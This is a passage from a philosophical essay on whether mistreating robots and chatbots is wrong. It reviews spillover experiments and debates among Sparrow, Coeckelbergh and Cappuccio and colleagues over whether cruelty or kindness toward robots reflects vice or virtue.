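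The result is also a correlation in a sample of 40. Strait and colleagues caution that the abusive users might have hostile personalities, or might have been in a bad mood that week, since all the tweets came from around the same time. Either way, nothing suggests that insulting Sophia made anyone ruder to people. The result fits better with the idea that some people are rude to everyone and everything. That supports Sparrow's view that how a person treats a robot can reveal their character, but it doesn't support the Kantian argument. Sweeney found the same weakness in the evidence on cruelty to animals.

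To show causation, an experimenter has to assign people to mistreat a machine and then measure how they treat other people. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, came close to this with a chatbot. In July 2025 they recruited Americans who supervised other employees and had them work on two writing and advice tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They randomly assigned participants to blame the chatbot and tell it that it should feel ashamed of its answers, to express anger at it, to praise it, or to stay neutral. Each participant then wrote a short email replying to Jamie, a fictional subordinate who had admitted to forgetting an important product test. Two raters who didn't know the group assignments scored 151 of these emails on a scale from 1 to 5.

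People who had blamed the chatbot wrote harsher emails than people who had praised it, scoring 2.21 against 1.38 for negative emotion and 2.08 against 1.21 for hostility. At first sight this is what Darling and Flattery would predict, since people practised being unpleasant to something that can't feel shame and were then more unpleasant to a person.

Yet this result isn't enough to support the argument. Bernays and colleagues report the difference between blame and praise, not between blame and a neutral tone, so the praise may have made people kinder without the blame making anyone harsher. They report no such effect for the people who expressed anger, although anger is at least as close to abuse as blame is. The participants were also following instructions, and someone just told to take a disappointed tone may keep it up for a few more minutes. Jamie didn't exist, so nobody was actually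 hostile to a person. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can test for such effects without asking anyone to do anything terrible.

*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two larger experiments, with 1,261 participants in total. Each participant worked with a partner for two and a half minutes to think up a funny caption for a photo. Half believed their partner was an AI and half believed it was a person called Alex, but the partner was always GPT-4. Participants then rated a caption by another supposed participant, Taylor. Those who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower marks, by 0.21 to 0.24 standard deviations. This effect is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who thought they had worked with an AI would be the harsher judge roughly 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

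Before rating Taylor, people in the AI group had also been more demanding and less warm towards their partner. Tey and colleagues think this attitude carried over into their ratings. That is plausible, but they didn't assign anyone to be demanding, so they haven't shown that this attitude caused the harsher rating. The behaviour was also hardly abuse, since the two groups did not differ significantly in politeness.

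The result is some evidence against Flattery's reply to Sweeney that appearances matter more than beliefs. The partner behaved almost identically in both groups, but people believed different things about it, and that was enough to change how they treated it, as Sweeney would expect. However, the experiment used typed conversation, and a physical robot that staggers when someone kicks it may well provoke reactions that belief can't override.

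Other experiments found effects on how people treat each other, but they varied what the machine did. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger had people play cooperation games with a bot or a person and then with someone new. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), who review this research in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, report that 4,171 people took part and that playing with an uncooperative bot made them less cooperative with people afterwards. They also describe work by Zhang and colleagues, in which people whom an AI had treated unfairly were less willing to punish a human wrongdoer who had nothing to do with it. In these experiments the person is more the victim than the abuser. They show that dealings with machines can affect dealings with people, but they do not show that kicking a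 robot does any harm.

Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill's research is more troubling for people who want to protect robots. According to LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, their research suggests that when an AI seems emotionally and socially human, people may start to treat real humans more like machines. Kim and McGill argue that people who see machines as more human come to see humans as less human, and this can happen without anyone abusing a robot. They ran five main experiments. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* explains that the first, with 195 participants, tested whether people who saw a robot as socially and emotionally capable were also more willing to mistreat human employees. If Kim and McGill are right, Flattery has an additional reason to want robots that look less sentient, but a campaign that encouraged people to treat robots as fellow creatures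 might worsen how people treat each other.

Gu and colleagues group these findings under the name "norm leakage", the idea that habits people pick up with AI carry over into how they deal with each other. They think the idea is plausible and worth testing, but they say that the evidence is limited and mostly concerns short-term effects, and that nobody knows how long the effects last or how large they are outside the laboratory. The one longer study they discuss followed people for four weeks and found that heavier users of AI reported socialising less with other people. It had no group that went without AI, so it can't show whether the heavier use or the reduced socialising came first.

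Little of this research concerns abuse, but people have argued over the same question about violent video games for decades. Lima and Morisseau see games as a reason to doubt that people carry their abuse of AI assistants into real life. They write that there is little evidence of this, and compare it with the fear that games make players violent, which they say researchers have largely revised. Flattery, as we saw, relies on the American Psychological Association's more worried reading. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an effect. A much smaller effect than violent crime, such as becoming somewhat less sympathetic, could be enough for the Kantian argument.

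Lima and Morisseau themselves cite evidence for these milder effects. They refer to research finding that sexist content in games influences players' attitudes, and to an experiment in which men with hostile attitudes to women were more likely to defend the existing gender order after hearing sexist jokes than after hearing neutral ones. They conclude that insulting a female-voiced assistant could do harm when other people are listening, because the listeners may take the insults as a sign of what is normal. Levy has a similar worry about children who watch their parents shout at a robot. Both claims could be true even if the Kantian argument is false.

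None of these experiments tested the central claim of the Kantian argument, that people who regularly override their sympathy for robots end up with less of it. They measured people once, usually within minutes, and most never measured sympathy for robots. A proper test would assign people to mistreat a lifelike robot, treat it kindly or use it without doing either, repeat this over several weeks, and measure their sympathy for people before and after. Lima and Morisseau similarly call for combining controlled experiments with long-term studies. Researchers would also need to check for the opposite result, since Sweeney's suggestion that smashing a robot might release aggression is just as untested. They could measure sympathy by asking participants for another email to Jamie, without waiting to see whether anyone gets hurt.

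## Whether cruelty to a robot is a vice and kindness a virtue

If the dying man who torments a robot does wrong, the wrong can't lie in anything he will do later. Robert Sparrow locates it in the man's character. Sparrow is inclined to believe that abusing robots makes people treat each other worse, but he expects an argument from such disputed effects to convince only people who already accept it. He therefore looks for a criticism of robot abuse that would hold even if the abuse didn't change how people treat each other.

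### How pretend cruelty can be real cruelty

Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, starts from an extreme case, a sex robot in the shape of a woman that can simulate refusing consent, struggling and crying for help. Nobody can literally rape a machine that has no will, but someone who forces himself on this robot acts out the rape of a woman. Sparrow thinks that enjoying this over a long period reveals him to be sexist, intemperate and cruel.

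The argument relies on the idea that vices, like virtues, are partly dispositions to feel and think. A man who regularly enjoys imagining a colleague's ruin is spiteful even if he never acts on it. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, applies this idea to robots in general. Only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot, he writes, so the pleasure is enough to make the act vicious even though the robot feels nothing.

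On this account, a kick is cruel only if the kicker has the relevant feelings. An engineer who kicks Spot to check its balance, and smiles because it stays up, isn't enjoying pain, real or make-believe.

Sparrow also criticises what a person does on the grounds that it reveals a fault in them, and this inference needs more support than he gives it. A diary can reveal that its author is full of envy, but there may be nothing wrong with writing it. Sparrow could answer that the man who torments a robot indulges a cruel desire, whereas the diarist only records an envious one. That seems a fair reason to criticise the man's behaviour. Whether it makes the behaviour wrong depends on how right action is related to character, and virtue ethicists disagree about that.

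### The dog, the butlers and the ex-partner

In the 2020 paper Sparrow describes three imaginary cases to persuade readers that they already judge people by how they treat robots.

Sparrow imagines a more realistic version of the robot dog Spot, which looks much like a real dog and flinches, cowers and cries out. A man beats it, grows more and more enraged, and finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. He owns the robot and bought it for this purpose, so he damages nobody else's property. Sparrow finds it hard not to think that the man is doing something morally reprehensible. Many readers will agree, but perhaps because they fear he will attack a person next. To judge the act without that fear, we can picture a calm man who enjoys the whimpering and who we know will never hurt anyone. He still seems cruel, but people who objected mainly because they feared what he might do next no longer have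 that reason.

Sparrow then imagines a man with two robot butlers, one white and one black. He is polite and gentle with the white one, but he orders the black one around, swears at it and sometimes beats it viciously. Sparrow suspects that many people would call this racist as well as wrong. Robots have no race, but he cites evidence from Christoph Bartneck and colleagues that people attribute race to them based on their surface colour. This is the most convincing of the three cases because it doesn't depend on the beating. If the man were merely curt with the black robot and polite to the white one, we could still see what was wrong with him without imagining that a machine was suffering, and his politeness to the white robot would be part of the evidence.

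In the remaining case, your ex-partner builds a realistic robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it. Sparrow thinks this would be wrong even if you never found out. He adds that your distress can't be what makes it wrong, because it is unclear why you should be upset if there were nothing wrong with it already. That seems right, but perhaps the ex-partner wrongs *you*, just as someone would by secretly reading your letters. If so, the case shows that people can use robots to mistreat each other, but it shows little about whether assaulting a robot that resembles nobody in particular is wrong.

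### Actors, players and target practice

If enjoying make-believe cruelty is vicious, an actor who beats a robot dog on stage might seem vicious, as might anyone who has enjoyed a shooting game. Some critics would defend them by appealing to the "magic circle", a boundary within which ordinary moral criticism doesn't apply to what people pretend to do. Sparrow has some sympathy for this, since art and literature would be fraught if every thought they prompted needed moral scrutiny. But people already condemn racist representations, and he sees no good reason to spare sexist ones.

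Zamir (2013), in *Unethical Acts*, finds that acting raises ethical questions even though people regard it as an unproblematic and laudable art. Still, on Sparrow's account, the typical actor who performs a beating is easy to defend against the charge of vice. She wants the audience to see what cruelty is like, and her satisfaction comes from the scene's success. If the director replaced the beating with an equally good scene about a picnic, she would lose nothing she cares about.

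In a 2017 paper, Sparrow imagines police officers and soldiers training on humanoid robots, and a passer-by who sneaks up on one of these robots while it is off duty and shoots it to experience what it is like to kill somebody. He uses the example to challenge the claim that raping robots leads to rape, since by the same reasoning "murdering" them would presumably lead to murder. The example also shows a difference in character, because the officer and the passer-by shoot at the same machine but only the passer-by wants it to feel like killing.

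People who play violent games have more varied motives. The philosopher Christopher Bartel writes that a player's actions may be fictional but their attitudes are not. Someone who plays a shooter for the aiming and quick reactions would have much the same fun if the enemies were clay pigeons. Bartel also mentions *Battle Raper*, a 2002 Japanese fighting game in which the player can choose to rape a defeated opponent. Apart from curiosity, it is hard to see why a player would choose that option except to enjoy the rape. One useful test is to ask how much of the enjoyment would remain without the apparent suffering. The man who bought a robot dog to beat would get little enjoyment from a punching bag, because it doesn't appear to suffer.

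This test isn't enough, because some people enjoy make-believe violence as violence and would be appalled by the real thing. Consenting adults who act out a rape fantasy together are an awkward case for Sparrow, since they seem to enjoy the kind of representation he condemns. Deniz Kaya, who also thinks that virtue ethics can assess what players do in games, uses Harry Frankfurt's theory of volition to sort the cases. Frankfurt distinguished between having a desire and wanting that desire to move one to act. An unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. We could say that a fantasy counts heavily against someone only if they endorse the desire in it, for example because they think women deserve such treatment. The couple's fantasy would then not count heavily against them, and neither would a horror fan's enjoyment of violent films.

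But it would also clear many people who hurt robots. A man who likes smashing a whimpering robot, but would hate to hurt a dog and is glad he feels that way, starts to look like the horror fan. Sparrow could insist that the man's pleasure is still a flaw, which seems plausible if he enjoys the whimpering itself and keeps going back to it. But it is a smaller flaw than the cruelty of someone who would hurt the dog if he could get away with it. To call someone cruel, we would need to know what they enjoy about hurting the robot and whether they endorse that desire. Sparrow says that character shows only over extended periods, so the people who watched Yang and colleagues' videos had little evidence for judging it.

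*Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* rejects an Aristotelian explanation as inadequate and argues that simulating wrongdoing is disrespectful, and therefore wrong to some degree whatever its effects. Because this account doesn't depend on the abuser's feelings, it would apply even to someone who beat a robot out of boredom and felt nothing, whom Sparrow would find hard to call cruel. But it also seems to count against an actor playing Macbeth, at least until the value of the play outweighs the disrespect, and it is odd to think that acting the part needs an excuse.

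Sparrow's 2017 paper has a similar problem where he argues that the community settles what an act with a robot represents. On this view, a man who has sex with a woman-shaped robot he desires purely as a robot is still acting out sex with a woman. This may be true of what his behaviour expresses to other people, but it is a poor guide to his character, which depends on what he wants.

### Why kindness might be different

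Someone might pat a robot dog every day, take it for "walks", give it "treats" and speak to it kindly. Sparrow doesn't think this shows real kindness, even if beating the dog shows real cruelty. He readily criticises people for how they treat robots, but he isn't sure he would ever praise them for it. He thinks this asymmetry is correct and defends it in two ways.

Sparrow begins with what he calls the precariousness of virtue. Following Aristotle, he holds that there are more ways to be vicious than virtuous, just as there are more ways to be sick than healthy, so apparent virtue is more likely to be false than apparent vice. Overlooking a virtue also does less damage than overlooking a vice, because a kind person whom nobody thanks will probably stay kind, while a cruel person whom nobody notices will probably go on being cruel. He therefore thinks we are right to be more suspicious of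 virtue than of vice.

The difference is clearest when people fail. A failed murder attempt is nearly as bad as murder, but a failed attempt to help isn't nearly as good as helping. If the attempt to help was hopeless from the start, we begin to doubt that the person wanted to help. Cruelty to a robot resembles the failed murder attempt, and kindness to a robot resembles the hopeless attempt to help.

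Sparrow admits that this argument doesn't fully establish his conclusion. He grants that kindness to a robot is "some evidence of a kind disposition", so the difference so far is one of degree. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, objects that even if people are quick to blame and slow to praise, perhaps they should praise kindness more. This is a fair reply to an argument from how people actually judge. But Sparrow also gives a reason for judging unevenly, which is that overlooking a vice is worse than overlooking a virtue. That reason supports being careful with praise, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to praise.

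Sparrow's stronger argument is about practical wisdom. Aristotle held that every virtue requires it, and Sparrow takes it to include knowing how the world works, since virtues aim at doing some good in the world. Kindness aims at the welfare of sentient creatures. A wise person would know that a robot has no welfare and that patting it therefore doesn't serve this aim. Vice doesn't require practical wisdom, since a foolish person can be as cruel as anyone else. Sparrow concludes that people can be kind to humans and animals but not to robots, and that acting out good behaviour with robots is at best morally neutral.

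In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. Its output included requests that Google consider its "personal well-being". In *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, Miyahara and Shimizu argue that someone who responds sincerely to such a request just because it resembles a human employee's shows too much compassion. On Aristotle's view, a virtue is a middle state between too much and too little, and finding the middle takes practical wisdom. A person with practical wisdom would at least pause to consider how a chatbot differs from an employee.

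Lemoine's critics thought he had made a factual mistake, but the woman with the robot dog may not be mistaken about anything. She may know that the dog feels nothing, as a child knows that a teddy bear can't drink tea. Sparrow complains that such people sometimes *substitute* representations for reality, which he also counts as a lack of practical wisdom. That criticism seems harsh if someone plays with a robot for ten minutes a day and is good to her friends.

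### The exceptions

Sparrow makes an exception for spontaneous reactions to what a robot represents. If a viewer winces when an engineer kicks Spot, the wince may come from concern for dogs, and if so, it is evidence of a kind disposition. He is more doubtful about deliberate acts, and finds it hard to see how patting a robot dog could express affection for real dogs.

It isn't so difficult to imagine real kindness to a robot. A widower who can no longer look after a dog might pat a robot one because he misses his own. Sparrow thinks kindness can't be real without someone to benefit, but he also thinks a man who beats a robot dog shows real cruelty, although no dog suffers. He therefore needs to explain why only kindness requires someone else to be affected.

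The best explanation may be that a cruel person can get what he wants from a robot. He enjoys the appearance of suffering even when he knows it isn't real. A kind person wants someone to be better off, and kindness to a robot can't achieve that. If this is right, kindness to a robot is incomplete, but it can still be a sign of a kind person. Sparrow's claim that people can't demonstrate real virtues towards robots is then too strong, though he may be right that they deserve little credit for treating robots well.

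Sparrow makes another exception for reasonable mistakes. Suppose a woman drags what looks like a drowning dog out of a river, and nobody in her place could have known that it was a robot. Sparrow says that her act might well be virtuous. He says only "might" because philosophers could also judge practical wisdom by the facts, whatever information the rescuer had. He expects such cases to be rare, since engineers are a long way from building robots that would fool a reasonable person for more than a moment.

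A dementia patient who takes Paro for a living seal is a harder case. She could not have known better, but most people would not find her mistake reasonable. Sparrow mentions both conditions, so it is unclear whether her tenderness counts as kindness on his account, though it would be strange to deny that she is being kind.

### Whether people share the intuition

Sparrow had not tested how many people share his intuitions when he wrote the 2020 paper, though audiences at his talks often seemed to. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) report the first experimental test in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*. They wrote 40 short stories about people dealing with robots, at ten levels from appalling to admirable. Each of 146 American adults read four stories from a single level, rated the person in each story on 24 statements about character, then answered three questions about how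 permissible, right and praiseworthy the behaviour was.

If people share Sparrow's intuitions, ratings of character should fall steeply as behaviour gets worse and rise only gently as it gets better, producing a curve with a single bend. Wang and colleagues found almost no such bend. A straight line accounted for 43% to 49% of the variation in the ratings, and allowing one bend raised this by at most half a percentage point. A cubic curve, which can bend twice, fitted somewhat better. The researchers conclude that participants praised kind behaviour towards robots as much as they condemned cruel behaviour.

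Some individual stories fit this conclusion. Emma, who shares her umbrella with a robot that can't touch water, scored 7.86 out of 10 for justice. Grace, who trips a cleaning robot and laughs when it falls, scored 3.06. The two scores are almost equally far from the middle of the scale, although only about 15 people rated each story.

The evidence is weaker than it first appears because answers to the three questions about how good or bad the behaviour was barely agreed with each other. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of such agreement, was 0.288, and researchers usually hope for at least 0.7. A measure this unreliable could easily hide a bend.

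Many of the stories also involve benefits or harms to people. In one at the admirable end, Ben insists on paying for his shopping when a robot cashier malfunctions, and in two of the stories about the worst behavior, a worker gets hurt. In some stories the robots cry or express gratitude, while Sparrow is talking about a robot that plainly can't benefit. His claim is also about how people *should* judge, so a survey can't refute it, but the experiment does cast some doubt on his impression that other people already agree with him.

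### Coeckelbergh's replies

Coeckelbergh's most direct reply is that vice, like virtue, requires knowledge. People who set out to do harm must know enough about the world and their victim to do it. He thinks they must also know they are doing wrong, since otherwise they have a bad habit rather than a vice. If ignorance rules out vice as well as virtue, the asymmetry between them disappears.

Sparrow's argument is stronger than this reply, which confuses different kinds of knowledge. A burglar needs to know how to pick a lock, but Aristotle called that sort of skill cleverness, and distinguished it from practical wisdom because bad people can have it. A slave owner who saw nothing wrong with whipping people was still cruel, so cruelty doesn't require knowing that one is doing wrong. An act can even show vice when the person is completely confused about what it will achieve, as when someone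 sticks pins in a doll to make a rival ill.

Coeckelbergh also argues that people could train kindness by simulation. A trainee pilot acquires real skills in a simulator without flying a plane, and someone might likewise practise kindness on a robot to be kind to people later. A person who did this deliberately would understand how habits form, which is part of knowing how the world works. Coeckelbergh also suggests that the practice may itself be real kindness, since the person practising performs the same actions.

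Sparrow can accept most of this. He doesn't deny that someone could become kind by practising with a robot, and he mentions the idea that children who look after a robot pet will be better able to look after a real one. He denies only that the practice is itself kindness. The pilot example supports this distinction, because a pilot training in a simulator doesn't travel anywhere.

Practicing kindness on robots may also fail to train people to be kind to living things. Pilots can learn from a simulator because the simulated plane stalls when a real one would. A robot dog that wags its tail whenever its owner pats it can't teach her to notice when a real dog wants to be left alone. A more realistic robot might do better, but whether kindness to robots carries over is as unsettled as whether cruelty does.

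Coeckelbergh makes a stronger objection when he asks how much false belief rules out virtue. Suppose someone knows that a robot is a machine but wrongly believes that it is intelligent, when a hidden operator controls it. If that one error were enough to rule out virtue, an animal lover with a single false belief about animals could not be kind to them either. Sparrow does need to say which errors matter, but he can do so fairly easily. Kindness requires a roughly true belief about whether the recipient can benefit, so someone who feeds a stray poodle, thinking it is a terrier, is still being kind.

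This repair is limited, though, because the charge of delusion applies only to people who think their robot can enjoy the attention. Coeckelbergh describes a person who is kind to a robot because they believe that kindness leads to more kindness. This person isn't mistaken about the robot, so Sparrow can't call them deluded. He could plausibly say that their real concern is for the people who will benefit later, but then their behaviour towards the robot does reflect well on them.

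The remaining dispute is about whether consequences matter to virtue. Coeckelbergh reads Sparrow as an agent-based virtue ethicist, for whom the moral quality of an act depends entirely on the agent's motives and character. Yet Sparrow says kindness to a robot is not real kindness because it does the robot no good, which looks like a judgement about consequences. Coeckelbergh thinks consequences are one of the things that matter to virtue. He doubts that it makes sense to call a totally isolated person virtuous if nothing they did could affect the world.

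Sparrow can answer that his test concerns what kindness sensibly aims at. Someone who gives water to an injured dog is kind even if the dog dies an hour later. This answer works for the argument from practical wisdom but not for the argument from precariousness, where Sparrow says that some virtues are "hostage to fortune" and that failed attempts to help earn less admiration. Coeckelbergh has therefore found a tension, but in the weaker of Sparrow's two arguments.

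His isolated person is less of a problem. We might never learn whether a castaway was patient or vindictive, but she could be either. If character mattered only when it had consequences, there would be nothing wrong with the dying man who torments a robot. Anyone who wants virtue ethics to condemn robot abuse whatever its effects would find that hard to accept.

Coeckelbergh complains more generally that Sparrow's test for kindness brings back the question of what robots can feel. Virtue ethics had seemed attractive because it let people condemn robot abuse without answering that question. The test does bring it back, but this is a problem only for someone who wanted to avoid the question altogether. Sparrow takes it as obvious that today's robots aren't sentient and openly relies on this. His conclusion would be less secure if people were seriously unsure whether some robot could feel, because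 a practically wise person might then be gentle with it just in case.

### Condemning abuse without recommending care

If Sparrow is right, virtue ethics gives people a reason not to enjoy tormenting robots but no reason to look after them. Suppose Spot falls down a stairwell and lies with its legs waving. Someone who enjoys its apparent distress may show a vice, but someone who walks past shows neither vice nor virtue, and someone who sets it upright has at most done its owner a favour. An owner who leaves an AIBO in a cupboard with a flat battery for ten years hasn't neglected anyone. Robots would be moral patients only in the thin sense that some ways of treating them deserve moral criticism.

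Sparrow calls this conclusion a mixed blessing for people who build social robots. It means that their design choices matter morally, but the most they can do is reduce the risk that their robots lead people astray. In the 2017 paper, he noticed a similar imbalance in his own work on companion robots for older people. He had argued that such robots contribute less to well-being than their advocates suggest, partly because pleasant experiences based on false beliefs don't necessarily make people better off. But he now had to accept that robots can harm their users by making them more vicious.

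Sparrow suggests that engineers could avoid many of the problems with sex robots by making them look so much like machines that sex with them would not represent sex with a person. Flattery's principle supports a similar approach to design, though Flattery worries about wearing down people's sympathy and Sparrow about what the act represents.

Sparrow accepts that if the way people treat robots shapes how they treat others, there might be a case for robots that encourage "kindness", even if it isn't really kindness. But such robots would also be riskier, since cruelty to them would presumably carry over to how people treat others in the same way. Nobody has shown that kindness to robots carries over, so a virtue ethicist who wants to recommend care for robots needs another reason to think that compassion towards a machine can be admirable. Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald try to provide one.

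## Compassion and social recognition as grounds for moral consideration

In *Sympathy for Dolores*, Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald respond to Sparrow, who doubts that kindness to a robot reflects well on anyone. They think that people can develop virtues as well as vices in their dealings with social robots, and they take this as a reason to treat the robots as moral patients. The title refers to a robot in the television series *Westworld*, in which people torture lifelike robots for entertainment. According to *Robotics Aids for Character Building* (Cappuccio, Sandoval and colleagues, 2021), the response grew out of an August 2017 panel discussion at the University of Wollongong, which was mainly about Sparrow's paper on robots and rape.

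### Consideration without rights

Cappuccio and colleagues reject both usual arguments for giving robots rights. One bases the rights on the robot's features, but today's robots have no sentience, self-awareness or preferences of their own. The other bases them on relationships between robots and people. Robots can already have relationships of a kind, but Cappuccio and colleagues see no reason why these should entitle a robot to anything as strong as a right. Using a test borrowed from Sparrow, they ask whether people would ever put preserving a robot ahead of a human's rights, and expect that they would not, however fond they were of the robot. Most people also think of robots as tools that serve somebody else's purposes, which is not how anyone thinks of a rights holder.

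Cappuccio and colleagues recommend that people treat social robots as a humane and compassionate person habitually would. They argue that users who mistreat robots harm themselves by becoming worse people, and they don't claim that mistreatment is bad for the robot. This lets them call a robot a moral patient, in the thin sense, while denying that it has any dignity that mistreatment could violate.

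### How an obedient robot could spoil its owner

Compassionate people have learned through years of practice to respond gently to a frightened face or a hurt tone of voice, without stopping to work out whether the person deserves it. Cappuccio and colleagues assume that compassion, empathy and respect are virtues because they regard them as fundamental values of a globalised society. A social robot may also have a face and a voice, and people respond to it out of the same habits even when they know it is a machine. In Coeckelbergh's summary of the view, a robot can foster virtue or vice as long as people's habits towards it are similar enough to their habits towards human beings.

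The robot also seems to respond to the person. Cappuccio and colleagues think this matters because people's sense of who they are depends partly on how others treat them. A new manager comes to feel like a manager when colleagues start bringing her their problems, and she usually comes to feel responsible for them too. A household robot treats its owner as a master. The owner doesn't have to earn this position by being wise, competent or fair, and nobody holds him to account for how he uses it. A human servant might sulk, argue or resign, but designers can program a robot to obey every order and ignore insults.

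Cappuccio and colleagues expect people to enjoy this kind of power, and fear that enjoying it every day would become a habit. The owner would come to expect others to serve him without ever challenging him, and would feel less and less responsible for them. They think that insecure people who constantly seek reassurance would be most at risk, and that children could pick up habits that are hard to lose. On this view, the owner's character suffers even if he never reaches the worst case, which is tolerating or copying such behaviour towards living creatures.

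This argument differs from Flattery's Kantian one, in which people lose their sympathy by overriding it. Here, people get used to a robot's obedience until they expect it from everyone. If unearned mastery is what corrupts people, a man who always says "please" and "thank you" to a robot that has never refused him anything may not be protected much by his good manners. He might do better with a robot that sometimes refused, or with no robot at all. The argument therefore gives people a better reason to be wary of obedient robots than to be compassionate towards them.

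The argument from recognition also needs evidence. Cappuccio and colleagues say they don't rely on any benefit to society, but whether obedient machines make people domineering is still an empirical question. They acknowledge that evidence is sparse and that nobody has done systematic long-term studies, so they rely mostly on a description of what mutual recognition is like for the people involved. They mention that educators and media experts worry about children who order Alexa and Siri around, but this worry doesn't show that the children become domineering. Their argument needs less evidence than Flattery's, because it has to show only a change in the owner, not harm to other people. They also repeat Sparrow's claim that abuse reveals a fault in the abuser, but that claim doesn't depend on recognition.

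### Why a social robot counts and a car does not

Cappuccio and colleagues use recognition theory mainly to answer Coeckelbergh, who raised three objections to such virtue arguments. The first was that virtue ethics gives no way of telling which things a virtuous person should treat with compassion (the problem of application). Even if virtue ethicists could produce a list, he argued, they would still have to explain why it includes social robots but not other advanced machines (the problem of justification). His third objection was that these arguments are indirect, since they value a robot only for how it reflects human nature. He expected virtue ethicists to end up appealing to what robots are, and so to face the same difficulty as the feature-based view, which is that today's robots are too simple.

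Social recognition theory, which the German philosopher Axel Honneth did much to develop, explains social relationships and roles by how people acknowledge one another. Two people have a full social relationship only if each recognises the other as someone who recognises them. An ordinary car doesn't greet its driver, show him loyalty or look hurt when he swears at it, even though it gives him far more physical power than a household robot gives its owner. Engineers design social robots to detect people's social behaviour and respond as a partner would. Cappuccio and colleagues conclude that social robots deserve consideration because users recognise them as social agents and the robots appear to recognise their users.

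This explains the difference between a companion robot and an ordinary car fairly well. Cappuccio and colleagues also claim that commanding an autonomous agent feeds people's egos incomparably more than driving a vehicle or handling a weapon does. They give no evidence for this, and driving a powerful car seems to feed some people's egos a great deal too.

However, recognition doesn't provide a sharp boundary. Peeters and Haselager (2019), in *Designing Virtuous Sex Robots*, describe the Sociable Trash Box, a robot from Toyohashi University of Technology that asks people for rubbish and bows when they hand it over. It seems to recognise people a little, so it presumably deserves a little consideration. A car that greeted its driver by name and apologised for a wrong turn would presumably deserve a little too. Cappuccio and colleagues can accept this, since they want moral judgements to reflect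 how vivid and deep an interaction is and how much it resembles one between people. They also extend their worries to digital assistants such as Alexa and Siri, which fits the finding that people sympathised with a mistreated smart speaker about as much as with a robot.

It is less clear whether the machine has to do anything. Cappuccio and colleagues write that robots needn't look human, because people can anthropomorphise almost anything, seeing intentions and feelings in it. If the user's imagination were enough, a car would count whenever its owner named it and talked to it. If the machine also has to respond, that car doesn't count, but robots then count partly because of something they can do, which is a feature of the robot, though a far more modest one than sentience. Requiring a response makes better sense of the comparison with cars, but it contradicts Cappuccio and colleagues'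 claim that the robot's own features play no role. Spot is also an awkward case for them, because in the video it doesn't greet anyone or seem to care who is kicking it, yet many viewers were upset on its behalf.

Cappuccio and colleagues answer the charge of human-centredness with an "ecocentric" version of virtue ethics, in which a virtuous person lives in harmony with everything around them. Such a person would be compassionate towards all things, natural or artificial, sentient or inanimate. But a car is inanimate, so this answer blurs the distinction between robots and cars that they needed recognition theory to draw. And if mistreating a robot is bad only for the user, any duty not to mistreat it is still indirect. They might have done better to accept that their argument is indirect and ask what is wrong with that.

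### Whether simulated recognition is enough

Cappuccio and colleagues argue that the human half of a relationship with a social robot is real, though the robot may not recognise its owner. Even the best social robots only imitate their half, producing roughly the right behaviour without understanding or feeling. But an owner who finds it rewarding to order a robot about really does enjoy it, and each repetition can strengthen the habit whether or not anybody is on the receiving end.

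One could also question whether recognition involves much more than behaviour. In *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, Brinck and Balkenius (2018) offer what they call a deflationary account. They understand recognition as acknowledging another as an individual, discuss how it shows in behaviour, and describe the benefits of building it into robots. If recognition consists largely of such behaviour, a robot could actually recognise someone rather than only appear to. Cappuccio and colleagues don't need this claim, because they are concerned with the effect on the human being.

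That effect may still depend on what the person believes. Somebody who sets their phone to address them as "Your Majesty" is unlikely to feel more important. Hegel, whose work inspired modern recognition theory, thought that a master gets little satisfaction from a slave's recognition because he doesn't regard the slave as someone whose recognition counts. This should apply even more to recognition from a machine. But flattery often works on people who know it is flattery, and a robot that seems delighted whenever its owner comes home might affect him over the years, whatever he believes about it. Tey and colleagues' caption experiment is some evidence that beliefs matter, but it lasted only a few minutes.

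### Whether a wise person would know better

Seeing that a robot is not a person takes little practical wisdom. Someone who sees this might still feel an urge to treat the robot as one, but would seem to have no good reason to do so. Coeckelbergh traces the idea behind this objection to Socrates and Plato, who thought that virtue depends on seeing the world accurately. He points out that one could deny this and hold that virtue depends on character or dispositions alone.

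Cappuccio and colleagues give a less drastic answer. They see character as a mixture of deliberate judgement and habit. People can't change their habits just by deciding to, and can only guide them through practice, as a pianist does. Cappuccio and colleagues also argue that practical wisdom includes feelings, rather than being a calculation that overrules them. A wise person often feels some of a friend's distress, and this is how she notices that the friend is upset. They fear that people who trained themselves to feel nothing for lifelike robots would damage this ability, which they need with each other.

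This explains why a wise person might keep feeling sorry for a robot, but not why she should act on the feeling. A nervous flyer who knows that the plane is safe can board it while still afraid. Likewise, someone can feel sympathy for a robot and still switch it off. The warning applies only to people who try to stop feeling that sympathy, and Cappuccio and colleagues don't show how much harm that does even to them. Surgeons learn to set aside their reluctance to cut people open, and most don't become callous.

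A more radical objection is that people have no stable characters for a robot to damage. The philosopher Gilbert Harman cites experiments in social psychology to argue that situations affect people's behavior more than character traits do, and that such traits may not exist. In one experiment of this kind, which John Darley and Daniel Batson published in 1973, theology students in a hurry were much less likely than unhurried ones to help a man slumped in a doorway.

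Cappuccio and colleagues take their reply from Nafsika Athanassoulis, who accuses Harman of looking only at outward behaviour. Aristotle distinguished virtuous people, who want to do the right thing, from continent people, who do it while struggling against temptation. He also distinguished vicious people from incontinent ones, who do wrong against their better judgement. A student who hurried past the man and felt terrible about it might be incontinent without being callous, but the experiment would record only that he didn't stop.

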